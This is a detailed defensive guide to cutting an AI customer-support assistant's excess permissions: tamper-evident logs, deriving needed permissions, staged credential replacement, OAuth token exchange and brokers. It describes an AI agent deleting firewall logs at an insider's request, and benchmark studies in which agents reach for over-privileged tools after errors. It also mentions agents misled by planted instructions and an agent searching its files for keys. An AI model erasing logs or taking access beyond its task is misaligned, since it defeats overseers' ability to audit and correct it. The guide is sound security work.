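An agent with wide access may be able to erase the evidence of what it did. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical agent that installs software patches and can write to any file. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and it does both. The Directorate and its partners recommend that agents have no write access to logs, and that a person review any request to delete log records.

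The assistant's software still has to submit records, but it can send them to a separate service that accepts new records and offers no way to change or delete old ones. That service should run under an account that the assistant can't use, with different administrators if the company is large enough.

A hash chain makes changes easier to detect. A hash is a short code that a program computes from some data, and even a small change to the data produces a different code. Each record's hash covers both the record and the previous hash:

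hash of record *n* = H(record *n*, hash of record *n* − 1)

If someone changes record 300, its hash no longer matches, and neither does any hash after it. But someone who can rewrite the whole store can recompute all the hashes, and someone who removes the last 20 records leaves a shorter chain that looks valid. Sending the latest hash to a separate system every hour helps with both problems, because someone who rewrites the store can't change the copies.

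Even a well-protected store won't contain records that never reached it. Shah and Kathrotia note that an attacker might flood the harness with events or overflow the space where it holds records before sending them. Booth and colleagues list tamper-proof logging of agents' actions among the questions on which NIST sought outside advice. A company can make its log much harder to falsify, but shouldn't describe it as tamper-proof.

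### Personal data, volume and retention

A detailed log of the assistant's work would contain customers' names, invoices and complaints, along with any passwords they had pasted into tickets. A thief who couldn't reach the CRM might find the same information in the log. The logging software should remove passwords, tokens and keys before it stores a record, because they may remain in backups even after someone deletes them from the log.

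For other sensitive values, the company can store a digest, or hash, of the value. An ordinary hash doesn't hide a customer number well. If there are a million possible numbers, a thief can hash them all in about a second and see which one matches. A keyed hash, like the fingerprints of secrets in the inventory, prevents this as long as the key stays secret. Shah and Kathrotia suggest using keyed hashes for identifiers and keeping the full text in a separate store with encryption or strict access controls.

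Digests make it harder to work out which permissions the assistant needs. A digest can show that the assistant opened the same ticket twice, but not that all its tickets came from the billing queue. The company should therefore keep broad categories readable, such as the queue, mailbox and record type.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents' long chains of reasoning can produce very large and repetitive logs. For the support assistant, storage shouldn't be much of a problem. If each of its 20,000 tickets a year leads to eight calls, and each call's record takes two kilobytes, the logs would total about 320 megabytes a year. Full transcripts at 200 kilobytes per ticket would add four gigabytes a year.

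Turning on read logging for the whole CRM could produce far more log entries, because it would also record every salesperson's reads. Some products can limit detailed logging to chosen accounts, which is another benefit of giving the assistant its own identity.

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires "high-risk" AI systems to be able to record events automatically. Under Article 26, an organisation that uses such a system must keep the logs it controls for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. These duties were due to begin in August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law has moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

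An assistant that answers billing complaints probably isn't high-risk, though one that assessed customers' creditworthiness would be. Data protection law applies to both, and the EU's version bars companies from keeping personal data longer than its purpose requires.

Six months would also be too short for the retrofit, since a log kept from April to October contains no January exports. A sensible compromise would be to keep the compact records for 13 months, which covers a full year with some margin, and delete full transcripts sooner. The company would then be less able to answer unforeseen questions the way Anthropic did, by using stored transcripts.

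### Should the company cut access first or observe first?

If you log activity before narrowing access, attackers can still use the broad access while you observe. But narrowing access first can break the service, and after one bad outage, managers may refuse to allow any more restrictions.

Both sides of this dispute are right about some permissions. A rough calculation shows what the choice depends on. Let *r* be the daily chance that someone abuses the excess permission, *t* the number of days the company would observe, and *H* the extra harm the permission would allow. Let *q* be the chance that the assistant needs the permission and *B* the cost of the disruption if it does. Cutting immediately is better if

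*r* × *t* × *H* > *q* × *B*

Suppose the assistant's access to mailboxes other than support has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being abused each day, and a leak would cost £2 million. Leaving that access in place while the company observes for 60 days then has an expected cost of about £12,000. If there is a 5% chance that some task needs another mailbox, and the disruption would cost £5,000, cutting the access now has an expected cost of £250.

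For the permission to close tickets, the chance of abuse is the same but the possible harm is only £20,000, so the expected cost of waiting is about £120. If there is an even chance that the assistant needs the permission, and a day of unclosed tickets would cost £10,000, the expected cost of removing it now is £5,000.

All these figures are guesses, and nobody knows the daily chance of abuse. But that chance would have to be 48 times smaller before it was better to wait to cut mailbox access, and about 42 times larger before it was better to cut the permission to close tickets now, so the company doesn't need precise numbers. The calculation also assumes that 60 days of logs would show whether the assistant needs the permission. They probably wouldn't if the assistant uses it only once a year, which makes waiting less valuable.

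How much disruption a cut causes depends heavily on how quickly someone can restore the access. An administrator may be able to put a permission back in minutes, but a deleted API key is usually gone for good, and every program that used it needs a new one. The company should cut access immediately if the possible harm is serious, neither the owner nor the code shows a need for it, and someone can restore it within minutes. If the harm is serious but restoring access would be slow, the company should prepare a way to restore it before cutting it, and set an alert for every use in the meantime. If the harm is minor, it should observe how the access is used.

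| Access | Possible harm | How quickly staff can restore it | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mailboxes other than support | Serious, and nobody can undo a leak | Minutes | Cut now |
| Deleting customer records | Serious | Minutes, if an administrator can change the role behind the token | Cut now |
| Changing invoices | Moderate, because backups exist | Minutes, now that the assistant has its own login | Observe through one month-end, then decide |
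| Closing tickets | Minor | Slow, if a new key is necessary | Observe |

Even when the company cuts a permission immediately, it should do so on a weekday morning, with the owner watching and the steps for restoring access written down. If it decides to observe a permission first, it should set an end date at the start. Otherwise the broad access is likely to stay, because the company can always decide to collect another month of logs.

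## How do you work out which permissions the system needs?

The CRM token in the example has 60 permissions. The company now has CRM logs whose coverage it has tested, and they show that the assistant used 14 of those permissions from July to September. Removing the other 46 would break a job the assistant does once a year, and would still leave it with a few permissions it has used but doesn't need.

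### Granted, used and needed

Three sets of permissions matter here. The granted set, *G*, is everything the credential allows. The used set, *U*, is everything the assistant did with the credential during the observation window, the period of recorded activity from which engineers infer its needs. The needed set, *N*, is everything its work requires. Over-privilege and under-privilege are the differences between what the assistant holds and what it needs:

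over-privilege = *G* − *N* (held but not needed)

under-privilege = *N* − *G* (needed but not held)

The minus sign means "take out of the first set everything that is also in the second".

An administrator can look up *G*, and good logs show most of *U*. No system stores a list of *N*, so engineers have to estimate it. They can start with *U* as a first guess, but the assistant may need a permission it hasn't used yet or may have used one it could do without. If engineers cut the token down to *U*, its over-privilege becomes *U* − *N* and its under-privilege becomes *N* − *U*.

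### Logs, code and a statement of the task

Besides the logs, engineers can estimate need from the assistant's code and tool definitions, or from a written statement of its job.

Working from code means listing the assistant's tools, finding the operations each tool can carry out, and looking up the permission each operation requires. The lookup can be laborious because documentation is often scattered and incomplete. In *Permissions on the Loose*, another account of their PrivLess study, Yeboah-Duako and Datta (2026) describe combining six sources of information about Amazon's services to get around this problem. Each source adds points to the permission that a call seems to need. Amazon's official list of actions adds three points, a guess from the call's name adds two, and a text search of the documentation adds one. A permission with four or more points gets a "high" confidence rating.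 Some calls need an extra permission only with certain settings, so PrivLess adds it only if the code uses those settings.

For an agent, this method gives the outer limit described earlier. It overestimates the access needed when a tool can do more than the work requires, such as a tool that edits any field in a customer's record when the assistant only corrects addresses. It can also miss permissions the system needs when a call is hidden inside a library.

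The people who run the work write the statement of the task. The head of support lists what the assistant must do, what it must never do, and which jobs come up only occasionally, and engineers translate each line into permissions. For example, "Send customers their annual statement" requires permission to export a payment history. This is the only one of the three methods that starts from the purpose of the access, so engineers can use it to question even a permission that the assistant uses every day.

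The weakness of working out permissions from descriptions of the system's work is that people describe work loosely. "Help customers with their accounts" would justify almost any permission in the CRM. People also leave out supporting steps they never see, such as the assistant checking a customer's preferred language before it replies.

| Source | Gives too much access when | Gives too little access when |
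|---|---|---|
| Logs | The assistant used a permission by mistake, under an attacker's influence, or in place of a narrower one | A task didn't come up during the window, or the log missed it |
| Code and tool definitions | A tool can do more than the work requires | The code hides a call |
| Task statement | The wording is vague, or it includes plans that never went ahead | The writer forgets a rare job or a supporting step |

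The three methods fail for different reasons, so the disagreements between them are often the most useful results. If the log shows a permission that the task statement doesn't explain, either the statement is incomplete or the assistant did something it shouldn't have. If a task in the statement needs a permission that never appears in the log, the task may be rare, or staff may have stopped doing it. A permission that appears only in the code is a good candidate for removal.

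### From log entries to a list of permissions

Engineers start by matching each logged event to the permissions it requires, since logs and permission settings often use different names. The CRM's log might record "customer.fetch" where the token's settings list "read customer". One event can also require two permissions, as when a search returns payment details along with names. Engineers list refused calls separately, because a refusal could mean that the assistant lacks a permission it needs, that the model made a mistake, or that someone was attacking the assistant.

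Next they group the events by identity, which is simple for the CRM because the assistant has its own token. A company with dozens of similar agents has to choose how to group them. *Assigning Privileges In An Access Control System* (Sanders and Yue, 2020), a patent application from the Colorado School of Mines, describes one option for human users. The software clusters accounts with similar behaviour and gives every account in a cluster all the permissions that any of them has used. Accounts that don't fit a cluster keep only the permissions they used themselves.

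Clustering helps when an account hasn't yet done a rare task but similar accounts have. It also spreads mistakes, because an attacker who misleads one agent can widen the access of the whole cluster. For agents, it would be safer to have the reviewer check any permission that only one member used.

The third step is to generalise the names of resources. If the log lists 4,000 customer numbers, a rule that allowed only those customers would fail as soon as a new one wrote in. The engineers replace the numbers with a category, ideally the narrowest one that will still cover future tickets. If all 4,000 are household customers and another team serves businesses, "household customers" is a better rule than "all customers". Some resources don't need generalising. The email log shows the assistant working in one mailbox, and nothing about its job suggests that it will need another.

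How far to generalise from a log depends partly on what the log is for. In *Mining Attribute-Based Access Control Policies from Logs*, Xu and Stoller (2014) wanted to recover an organisation's current rules so that it could move them to a new system. Because logs give "only a lower bound on the entitlements", Xu and Stoller let the derived rules allow more than the log contains. *Automatically reducing privilege for access control policies*, a paper from Amazon, instead assumes that a policy shouldn't allow more than the observed requests, and proposes changes that bring an existing policy closer to that. A retrofit is closer to Amazon's problem, but its rules for names such as customer numbers need to allow some values that aren't in the log, as Xu and Stoller's do.

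The engineers then add tasks that didn't occur during the window. They can find these by asking owners about year-end work, audits, customers' requests for a copy of their data, and recovery after an outage. They should record the name of the person who asked for each task and the date it is next due. If nobody can give a date, the task may not be needed.

Finally, the owner of the CRM and the head of support review the list. They need to see how often the assistant used each permission, when it last did so, and how well the log covers that kind of action. To keep a dangerous permission, they should be able to say which task it served, not just that the assistant used it.

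### What the cloud providers' tools do

Several providers offer tools that carry out part of this work. In 2025 three of the best known worked roughly as follows (IAM stands for identity and access management):

| Tool | Evidence it uses | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| AWS IAM Access Analyzer | Drafts a policy from up to 90 days of an account's AWS audit log | Individual actions on stored data, such as reading a file, and the right to pass a role to a service |
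| Google's IAM recommender | Compares an account's roles with the permissions it used, normally over 90 days, and keeps some unused ones that a model predicts it will need | Access from outside Google's IAM system, such as permissions set inside Kubernetes |
| GitHub's token-permission monitor | Records the requests an automated workflow makes with its temporary token, and can combine several runs | Anything the workflow didn't do in those runs |

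The assistant could stop working if an engineer applies the AWS draft policy without adding back permission to read stored data. Google's predictions should prevent some breakages, but they come from patterns of use across many accounts, which an assistant with an unusual job may not match.

Yeboah-Duako and Datta criticise the AWS tool and Google's Security Command Center for finding excess permissions only after a company has deployed them. The objection is fair for a new program, but in a retrofit the excess permissions are already deployed. The bigger limitation for the invented company is that each tool covers only its own provider's platform. None of them can assess the CRM token, so the engineers have to do that themselves.

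### What a 90-day window misses

A task that happens on one day a year has about a 25% chance (90 ÷ 365) of falling inside a randomly placed 90-day window. A tool that relies on such a window will therefore treat the task's permissions as unused about three times out of four. If the assistant has two yearly tasks at unrelated times of year, the chance that the window includes both is about 6%.

Spreading a task over several days only slightly raises the chance that the window will catch it. If the assistant produces annual statements on every day of January, a 90-day window needs to overlap any one of those 31 days, and the probability rises to 120 ÷ 365, or about 33%.

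A randomly timed window of logs would have to last about 347 days to have a 95% chance of catching a task that runs one day a year. In practice, engineers use the most recent 90 days, so whether the logs include the task depends on the time of year they do the work.

### Sanders and Yue's test on real cloud logs

A longer window has a drawback too, because it keeps permissions for work that has since ended. Sanders and Yue (2019), in *Mining Least Privilege Attribute Based Access Control Policies*, measured this trade-off on real records. They used 4.7 million audit log events from a software company that used 77 AWS services. The events were generated by 38 people over 16 months from March 2017. The data was unusually suitable because the company's policy allowed nearly everything, so the log should contain most of what people tried to do.

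Sanders and Yue treated each access policy as a prediction about what people would need next. They derived a policy from an observation period and checked it against the operation period that immediately followed. They counted any action the policy would have refused as under-privilege, and any permission it granted but nobody used as over-privilege.

Their rules could depend on circumstances as well as on the person and the action. If a user called Alice always starts servers in one region, for example, a rule can allow her to start them only there. The algorithm looks for combinations of details that often appear together in the log, and turns each combination into a candidate rule. It scores the candidates with this formula:

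score = coverage rate + *ω* × (1 − over-privilege rate)

The coverage rate is the share of still-uncovered log entries that the rule would allow. The over-privilege rate is the share of all possible combinations that the rule would allow but that don't appear in those entries, and *ω* sets the balance between the two rates. The algorithm keeps the best rule, removes the entries it covers, and repeats until none are left.

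Before they began, the researchers also replaced internet addresses with the US state or country the request came from, and sorted browser and software versions into ten groups. Without these groups, a rule might have stopped working whenever someone updated a browser.

Changing *ω*, which sets the balance between the two kinds of error, moved the over-privilege rate between about 5% and 99.8% across the plotted range, so the loosest policy allowed almost everything. Anyone who copies the method should test whether raising *ω* tightens or loosens the rules, because the formula implies that it tightens them, but the paper's discussion of its results describes the opposite.

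The length of the observation period mattered less. Sanders and Yue tried 7, 15, 30, 45 and 60 days, and longer periods generally reduced under-privilege but increased over-privilege. Their combined score for this trade-off, where 1 is perfect, was 0.9963 for 7 days, 0.9993 for 30 and 0.9987 for 60. They used 30 days for most of their other tests.

The researchers also tested a simpler method from their earlier paper, *Minimizing Privilege Assignment Errors in Cloud Services*. It grants exactly the permissions people used during the observation period. The only way to trade off refused legitimate actions against unneeded access was to change the length of that period, so they varied it from 3 to 120 days. With 30 days of logs, the newer method refused fewer legitimate actions than the simpler one did with 120 days, and allowed less unneeded access than the simpler one did with 3 days. Generalising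 well from the logs can therefore help more than collecting several more months of them.

These scores understate how disruptive the policies would be for the people affected. The company's logs averaged nearly 300,000 events a month, so a policy that allowed 99.9% of them would still refuse about 300 actions each month. The measure also counts every event, so a yearly task has almost no weight, and a policy could block every year-end job and still score close to 1. The over-privilege figures need similar care because most of the tests had 510 million possible combinations, and 5% of those is about 25 million.

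The invented company can use the same test without the algorithm. Engineers can draw up a list of permissions from the July and August logs, then count how many September calls the list would have blocked. The list isn't ready if it would have blocked calls needed for ordinary tickets.

### Why an agent's log is weaker evidence

Sanders and Yue left service accounts out of their study because the events those accounts generated were "very consistent", and a good policy was easy to derive from the log. The nightly billing job is similarly consistent. An agent is formally a service account, but its log looks more like a person's. People in the study used an average of 66 different kinds of action in the first month and 168 over the full 16 months. The two averages cover different groups of people, but they suggest that one month of logs can show well under half of the kinds of action that varied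 work involves.

An agent can also use different permissions on two runs of the same task. To answer a question about a late parcel, the assistant may read the delivery record one day and search the customer's whole history the next. The log then shows both permissions as used, although the task needs only one.

An agent may also have been following someone else's instructions. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that planning steps, retrieved documents, other agents and arguments written by the model can all come between a person's request and the agent's action. Even a malicious request counts as use of a permission, so engineers should trace each sensitive use back to the ticket that led to it before treating it as evidence that the system needs the permission.

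The remaining weakness is that an agent may choose a powerful tool when a weaker one would do. Two experiments from 2026 measure how often this happens.

### How often agents choose more power than they need

Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, built a test called ToolPrivBench with 544 invented tasks. Each task comes with three ordinary tools and three with more privilege, and any one of the six can complete it. In one task, the agent has to record that an employee has a new manager. It can use the standard personnel form or write directly to the employee database, which bypasses the usual checks. Two AI models and then human reviewers confirmed that the ordinary tools were sufficient, so an agent never had a good reason to use a more privileged one.

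The agents had up to five turns, and the ordinary tools returned temporary errors such as a failed connection. Yang and colleagues counted how often an agent used a powerful tool before trying all the ordinary ones. Among 11 models, the rate was highest for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, at 64.9%. Six models exceeded 30%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%.

Errors made the use of powerful tools much more common. GPT-5.2 started with one in only 5 of the 544 tasks, but switched to one after trying one ordinary tool in 13 tasks and after trying two in 35.

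Ordinary safety training didn't reliably reduce the use of powerful tools. Yang and colleagues trained two small models with a method that teaches agents to refuse harmful requests. Both became far less likely to do harm, but one used powerful tools only slightly less often, and the other's rate of using them rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed specifically at privilege worked better and cut Qwen3-8B's rate to 27.0%. A company that rents a model from a vendor usually can't retrain it that way.

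Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, tested a simpler method. They ran the same 544 tasks on eight models and added a label to each tool's description, such as "administer, cost 9/10". Nothing enforced the labels. In other runs, they told the model to follow least privilege and to retry a failed tool before trying a stronger one, with or without the labels. As a control, they used labels in the same format that gave only the tool's response time.

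In their version of the test, each ordinary tool failed on the first call and worked on the second. The results for Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model, show why it matters which behaviour one counts:

| What the model received | Used a powerful tool before trying every ordinary one | Used a powerful tool at any point | Completed the task without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
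| Response-time labels | 42.5% | 78.7% | 19.5% |
| Privilege labels | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Privilege labels and instruction | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

The labels mostly delayed the problem, as the third column shows, although they halved it by the measure in the second column. With labels alone, the model tended to try each ordinary tool once, get three errors, and then use a powerful tool anyway. The instruction helped more, probably because it told the model to try the same tool again.

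The third column matters most to someone reading logs, because a log records every use of a powerful tool, whether early or late. With no help, five of the eight models used a powerful tool in more than 60% of the tasks, although no task required one. Software that derives permissions from logs would have kept nearly all of that access.

Those rates overstate what a normal log would contain, since real tools don't fail on every first call. When Parkinson and colleagues removed the errors, two Qwen models' use of powerful tools fell from 70% and 88% of the tasks to 8% and 6%. They didn't repeat that check on the larger models. Results can also vary a good deal between set-ups. Yang and colleagues reported 55.9% for Llama-3.1-8B, while Parkinson and colleagues found 12.9% with the same tasks and measure. Both experiments used simulated tools, and newer models may behave differently.

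Engineers can check whether uses of a broad permission follow errors. If most come straight after a narrower call failed, the assistant probably used the broad permission as a fallback, and it may only need to retry the narrower call.

The company could also add the labels and the instruction before the observation window begins, so the log contains fewer unnecessary uses. MCP already lets a server attach hints about a tool's effects, though Parkinson and colleagues found no study of whether agents use them. The company should write the labels itself rather than take them from the tool's developer, because models largely kept following the labels when the researchers randomised 30% of the label values. An attacker who could edit a label could therefore steer the assistant towards the wrong tool.

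Neither measure replaces narrower permissions, which can themselves leave tasks unfinished. In the experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely used powerful tools, but with no help it completed only 19.9% of the tasks, mostly because it tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. That is safe, but it would leave customers waiting for an answer. Once the broad permissions are gone, the assistant's software should retry temporary failures itself.

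### The CRM token, worked through

The engineers start with the 60 permissions the token carried before the company removed the right to delete customer records. The logs from July to September show 14 of them in use.

They then look at how the assistant used each of the 14, and find three that a narrower one on the same list could replace:

| Broad permission | What the assistant used it for | Narrower permission already in use |
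|---|---|---|
| Edit any customer field | Correcting addresses, usually after a narrower call had timed out | Edit contact details |
| Search all customers | Finding a customer whose number was in the ticket | Read one customer record |
| Run any report | Listing one customer's past complaints | Read contact history |

Matching names aren't enough to justify a replacement, so the engineers rerun a sample of the tickets behind each broad permission on a test copy of the CRM, with only the narrower permission available. If all 60 tickets in a sample succeed, the failure rate could still be as high as 5% by the rule of three, so they test more tickets where a failure would be serious. In this example, all three replacements work.

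Next they look for needs that didn't come up during the window. They know from the code and the head of support that customers request annual statements each January. Producing a statement requires permission to export a payment history and to attach a document to a customer's record. Both permissions are among the original 60, but neither appeared in the log.

| Step | Change | Permissions |
|---|---|---|
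| Granted to the token | | 60 |
| Remove those with no recorded use | −46 | 14 |
| Remove those that a narrower one replaces | −3 | 11 |
| Restore those needed for annual statements | +2 | 13 |

The assistant therefore needs 13 permissions, and the original token's over-privilege was 60 − 13 = 47 permissions. A token cut down to the 14 used permissions would have kept three that the assistant doesn't need and lacked two that it does, and nobody would have noticed the missing ones until January.

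Thirteen is still an estimate, because there may be another yearly task that the code didn't reveal and the head of support didn't remember. The number of permissions also doesn't show how many records each one covers, and the token can still read any customer's record. The company could reduce the standing access a little further by enabling the two statement permissions only in January, provided that someone is responsible for switching them on.

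The engineers should write next to each of the 13 permissions why the system needs it, which task it serves and who confirmed the reason.

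## How do you replace broad credentials without breaking the system?

Engineers can replace a broad credential safely by creating a narrow one alongside it, moving the assistant across in stages, and destroying the old one once nothing depends on it. The CRM token is a good example because the company already has a list of the 13 permissions the assistant needs. The old token still has 59, because the company has so far removed only the right to delete customers.

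An administrator could instead remove the 46 unneeded permissions from the old token. That would be quicker, but it would affect every ticket at once, along with any other program that uses a copy of the token. The secret would also stay the same, so a thief who copied it in 2024 could keep reading customer records.

### The sequence for one credential

The CRM's administrator first creates a new token with the 13 permissions. An engineer then tries it on the test customer, checking that all 13 work and that the CRM refuses calls that need any others. The refusals need testing because a token that accidentally has full access would pass every other test. The engineer should also produce a test annual statement now. Otherwise the first attempt will come in January, after the old token is gone.

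The next step is a dry run, in which a new rule records the calls it would have refused but blocks none. The assistant keeps using the old token while a gateway checks each call against the list of 13 permissions. The dry run covers every ticket, or about 55 a day at 20,000 a year, so 300 tickets take less than a week. If those 300 produce no would-be refusals, the rule of three puts the share of tickets that need a permission outside the list below about 1%.

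The gateway can apply only the engineers' understanding of the CRM's permissions, and the CRM may require one that its documentation doesn't mention. Engineers can look for these gaps by repeating some of the assistant's reads with the new token and comparing the results. They shouldn't repeat changes, because the CRM would make each one twice. A dry run also can't show how the assistant responds to a refusal, because no requests are refused during the run. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, errors made agents more likely to use a powerful tool.

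The engineers then move real work to the new token, starting with about 10% of tickets. They choose tickets by number so that each ticket uses the same token for every call. At 10%, the new token handles five or six tickets a day and would take almost two months to reach 300. This stage is mainly for catching faults that affect many tickets, so three days should be enough. At 50%, the new token would reach 300 tickets in about 11 days.

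If the CRM refuses the new token, a person should decide whether to go back to the old one. If the software retried with the old token automatically, customers would never notice a mistake in the new token's list of permissions, but the new limits would protect nobody. For example, if a stranger's message led the assistant to attempt a bulk export, the CRM would refuse it, and the software would then carry it out with the old token.

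During the move, someone should trace every refusal to its ticket. If the work requires a missing permission, the administrator adds only that permission to the new token. If the model chose the wrong tool, a clearer error message may be enough. If planted instructions caused the call, the limit worked as intended, and the security staff need to know about the attempt.

Some systems leave out the fields a token can't read instead of refusing the request. The assistant might then wrongly tell a customer that her account has no phone number. So engineers should also compare how many tickets the assistant solves with each of the two tokens, how many it passes to a person, and how many customers reopen.

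Once every ticket uses the new token, the administrator disables the old one but doesn't delete it yet. If the CRM can't disable a token, removing all the token's permissions has much the same effect. Any forgotten program that still depends on the old token will fail, and the CRM's log may show where its requests come from. Five weeks is a reasonable wait because it includes a month-end. The administrator then revokes the old token permanently.

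| Stage | Rollback | Who may use it |
|---|---|---|
| Create and test the new token | Delete it | The engineer doing the work |
| Dry run | Turn off the comparison | The engineer doing the work |
| Move 10%, then 50% of tickets | Send all tickets back to the old token | Any engineer on duty, without asking first |
| Move all tickets | Send them back for up to 24 hours | Any engineer on duty, who must tell the CRM's owner |
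| Disable the old token | Enable it again for up to four hours | The CRM's owner and the head of security together |
| Revoke the old token | None; add the missing permission to the new token | The CRM's owner |

Rolling back requires more authority in the later stages. Early on, it keeps customers served and gives the assistant no access that it didn't already have. After the company disables the old token, rolling back reopens access that the company had closed. The time limits should expire automatically, since an emergency rollback could otherwise easily last for years. The assistant must not be able to change the setting that chooses between the tokens.

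To confirm that the old token no longer works, an engineer makes a harmless call with it, such as reading the test customer's record. The CRM should reject the token itself, because an error such as "customer not found" does not show that the token has stopped working. The engineer should try every route that accepted the token, including any bulk-export service or older version of the interface. Repeating the test the next day is worthwhile, in case part of the system still relies on an earlier authorisation decision. With a database login, the administrator should also close any open connections, because disabling the login often leaves them open.

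### Why a smaller scope may leave the old access alive

The email connection needs an extra check because it uses OAuth. A program that uses OAuth often holds two tokens. The access token lets the program into the mailbox and typically expires after about an hour. The refresh token lasts much longer, and the program uses it to get new access tokens without asking anyone to consent again.

The company has already cut the grant back to the support mailbox. It now wants to limit the scope to reading and sending messages, so that the assistant can't, for example, create rules that forward mail elsewhere. If engineers change the scope the assistant requests, the change applies only from the next consent, and the old refresh token still carries the scope approved in 2024.

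Under the OAuth 2.0 standard, a program that uses a refresh token without naming a scope asks for everything in the original grant. A copy of the old refresh token in a backup could therefore still produce access tokens with the wider scope, even though the assistant's settings look correct.

Providers can handle this differently. One might cancel old refresh tokens after a new consent, while another might keep both sets working. The company can check with a test account:

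1. Consent to the wide scope and save the refresh token.
2. Change the requested scope and consent again.
3. Use the saved refresh token to get an access token.
4. Try an action that only the wide scope permits.

If the action succeeds, an administrator has to revoke the old grant. The engineers should check whether revoking it cancels the new tokens, because a provider may revoke everything that one application holds for one user. They can avoid this by registering the narrow version as a separate application, which also lets both grants stay active during the staged move. Access tokens issued before the revocation may keep working until they expire, so the last test should wait until then.

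### Tokens that last minutes or cover one task

A narrow token is still useful to a thief if it works for years. NIST's *Back to the Future*, published in August 2026, points out that a static API key doesn't prove identity, because anyone who has the key can use it. The article calls tightly scoped tokens that work at only one receiving system an essential starting point, and says an agent's credentials should be as short-lived as the agent. On 15 September, NIST (2026) finalised separate guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse.

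A thief who copies a token that lasts ten minutes can use it for at most ten minutes. Short lifetimes help much less if the thief can also copy the refresh token or key that produces new tokens. NIST mentions a partial remedy called Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession (DPoP), in which the program signs part of each request with a private key, so a stolen token is useless without that key. A thief who controls the assistant's server might still be able to use both the token and the key.

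Short-lived tokens can also cause an outage if they expire before they are renewed, as an expired credential did in a case from 1Password's survey. The software should renew a token well before it expires, perhaps halfway through its life, and alert someone if the renewal fails.

Another standard lets a program swap one token for another. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *RFC 8693*, define this as token exchange. Suppose Priya, a support worker, asks the assistant about a customer. The assistant's software sends a request to the authorisation server, the system that issues tokens. In simplified form, the request contains:

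```
subject_token   Priya's token
actor_token     the support assistant's token
audience        CRM
scope           read_customer
```

The server checks its rules and returns a new token:

```
sub             priya
act.sub         support_assistant
audience        CRM
scope           read_customer
expires_in      300 seconds
```

The new token now shows that the assistant is acting and that Priya authorised it, which is called delegation. The company should choose this over impersonation, which the standard also covers, because an impersonation token would name only Priya, and the CRM's log would look as if she had opened the record herself.

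API Evangelist's *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)* describes token exchange as a natural way to give an agent a credential for one task. But the new token is only as narrow as the server's rules make it. If the agent keeps Priya's original token, an attacker who controls the agent can use that instead of the narrow one. Software outside the agent should therefore hold the original token and exchange it for the narrow one.

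*OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) notes that existing standards give no consistent way to represent an agent acting for someone across different kinds of token. It proposes separate fields for the registered application, the person who authorised the action and the agent that carried it out. The proposal is an individual draft with no official standing. A company should check that its CRM reads and logs the "act.sub" field, because otherwise the extra information will be lost.

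Token exchange also works better for Priya's question than for a customer's ticket. The customer who complained about the double charge has no account on the company's authorisation server, so she has no token to exchange. The software could instead use a token for the support service and request access only to her record.

An ordinary scope such as "read_customer" can't express that limit, because it doesn't name a customer. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *RFC 9396*, add a field called "authorization_details" for this kind of precision. A request for one customer's record might look like this:

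```
"authorization_details": [
  {
    "type": "customer_record",
    "actions": ["read"],
    "identifier": "88213"
  }
]
```

The assistant's software should take the customer number from the ticket's verified details. If the model supplies the number, someone can mislead the model into requesting a different customer's record, and the authorisation server may issue a valid token for it.

The CRM also has to understand the "customer_record" type and enforce it. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026) notes that the standard gives programs no way to look up what a type means, so developers have to agree on it separately. The draft proposes a lookup and a standard error for requests that lack the necessary details. That error would make refusals during a staged move easier to diagnose.

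Cloud platforms have a similar feature for their own services. In Amazon's cloud, a program can take on a role for a limited session and add a policy that can narrow the role's permissions for that session but can't widen them. If the role can read every invoice PDF and the session policy covers only customer 88213, the session can read only that customer's PDFs.

This protects the other PDFs only if the agent can't start a new session without the policy, so other software should start the sessions. When an administrator removes the right to start sessions, existing sessions may continue. The administrator has to block them or wait until they expire.

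### Keeping the secret away from the agent

A broker is a gateway that also holds the credentials. To read a ticket, the agent sends the broker a request without a ticketing key. The broker identifies the agent, checks the request, adds the key and forwards the request to the ticketing system. It removes any secrets from the reply before returning it to the agent. The model can't reveal the key because the key never enters the text it processes, and an agent that searches its own files, as the one at PocketOS did, won't find the key there.

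Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) applies part of this idea to outside organisations that test its models' hacking skills. By default, the test environment should connect only to the model's interface, and the keys for that interface should stay outside the environment. Project Navi LLC's proposal for coding agents goes further by putting the untrusted agent, a broker and a privileged program that carries out approved actions in separate containers. The proposal includes no test results.

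A broker that holds the key but forwards every request gives a misled assistant the same access as before. Surapani and colleagues argue that software should check each tool call when it happens instead of relying on a broad credential from the start. MeriTalk's *Agencies Urge AI Agent Access Limits, Weigh Human Oversight* (2026) reports that at an October 2026 event in Washington, Felipe Fernandez of the security company Fortinet Federal also recommended controls outside the agent and a way for the responsible staff to stop it. A broker is a convenient place to put both the controls and the means of stopping the agent.

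A broker could also hold a risky call until a person approves it. At eight calls a ticket, requiring approval for every call would mean about 440 decisions a day, and staff would soon click "allow" without reading. NIST compares this to attacks that send someone so many login prompts that they eventually accept one. Officials at the Washington event disagreed about how much human involvement is practical. The company should probably require approval only for rare and serious actions, such as sending a payment history to an address that isn't on the customer's account.

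The broker is an attractive target because it holds every key, and the assistant stops working if the broker fails. Administrative access to the broker must be restricted, and it needs a second copy that can take over. During an outage, staff may want to put the keys back in the assistant's configuration, so the rollback plan should forbid that and have people answer tickets instead.

### Older systems that offer all or nothing

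Many older systems can't issue any of these tokens, and any working account on them can do almost everything. The company then has to put something that permits less access between the assistant and the data.

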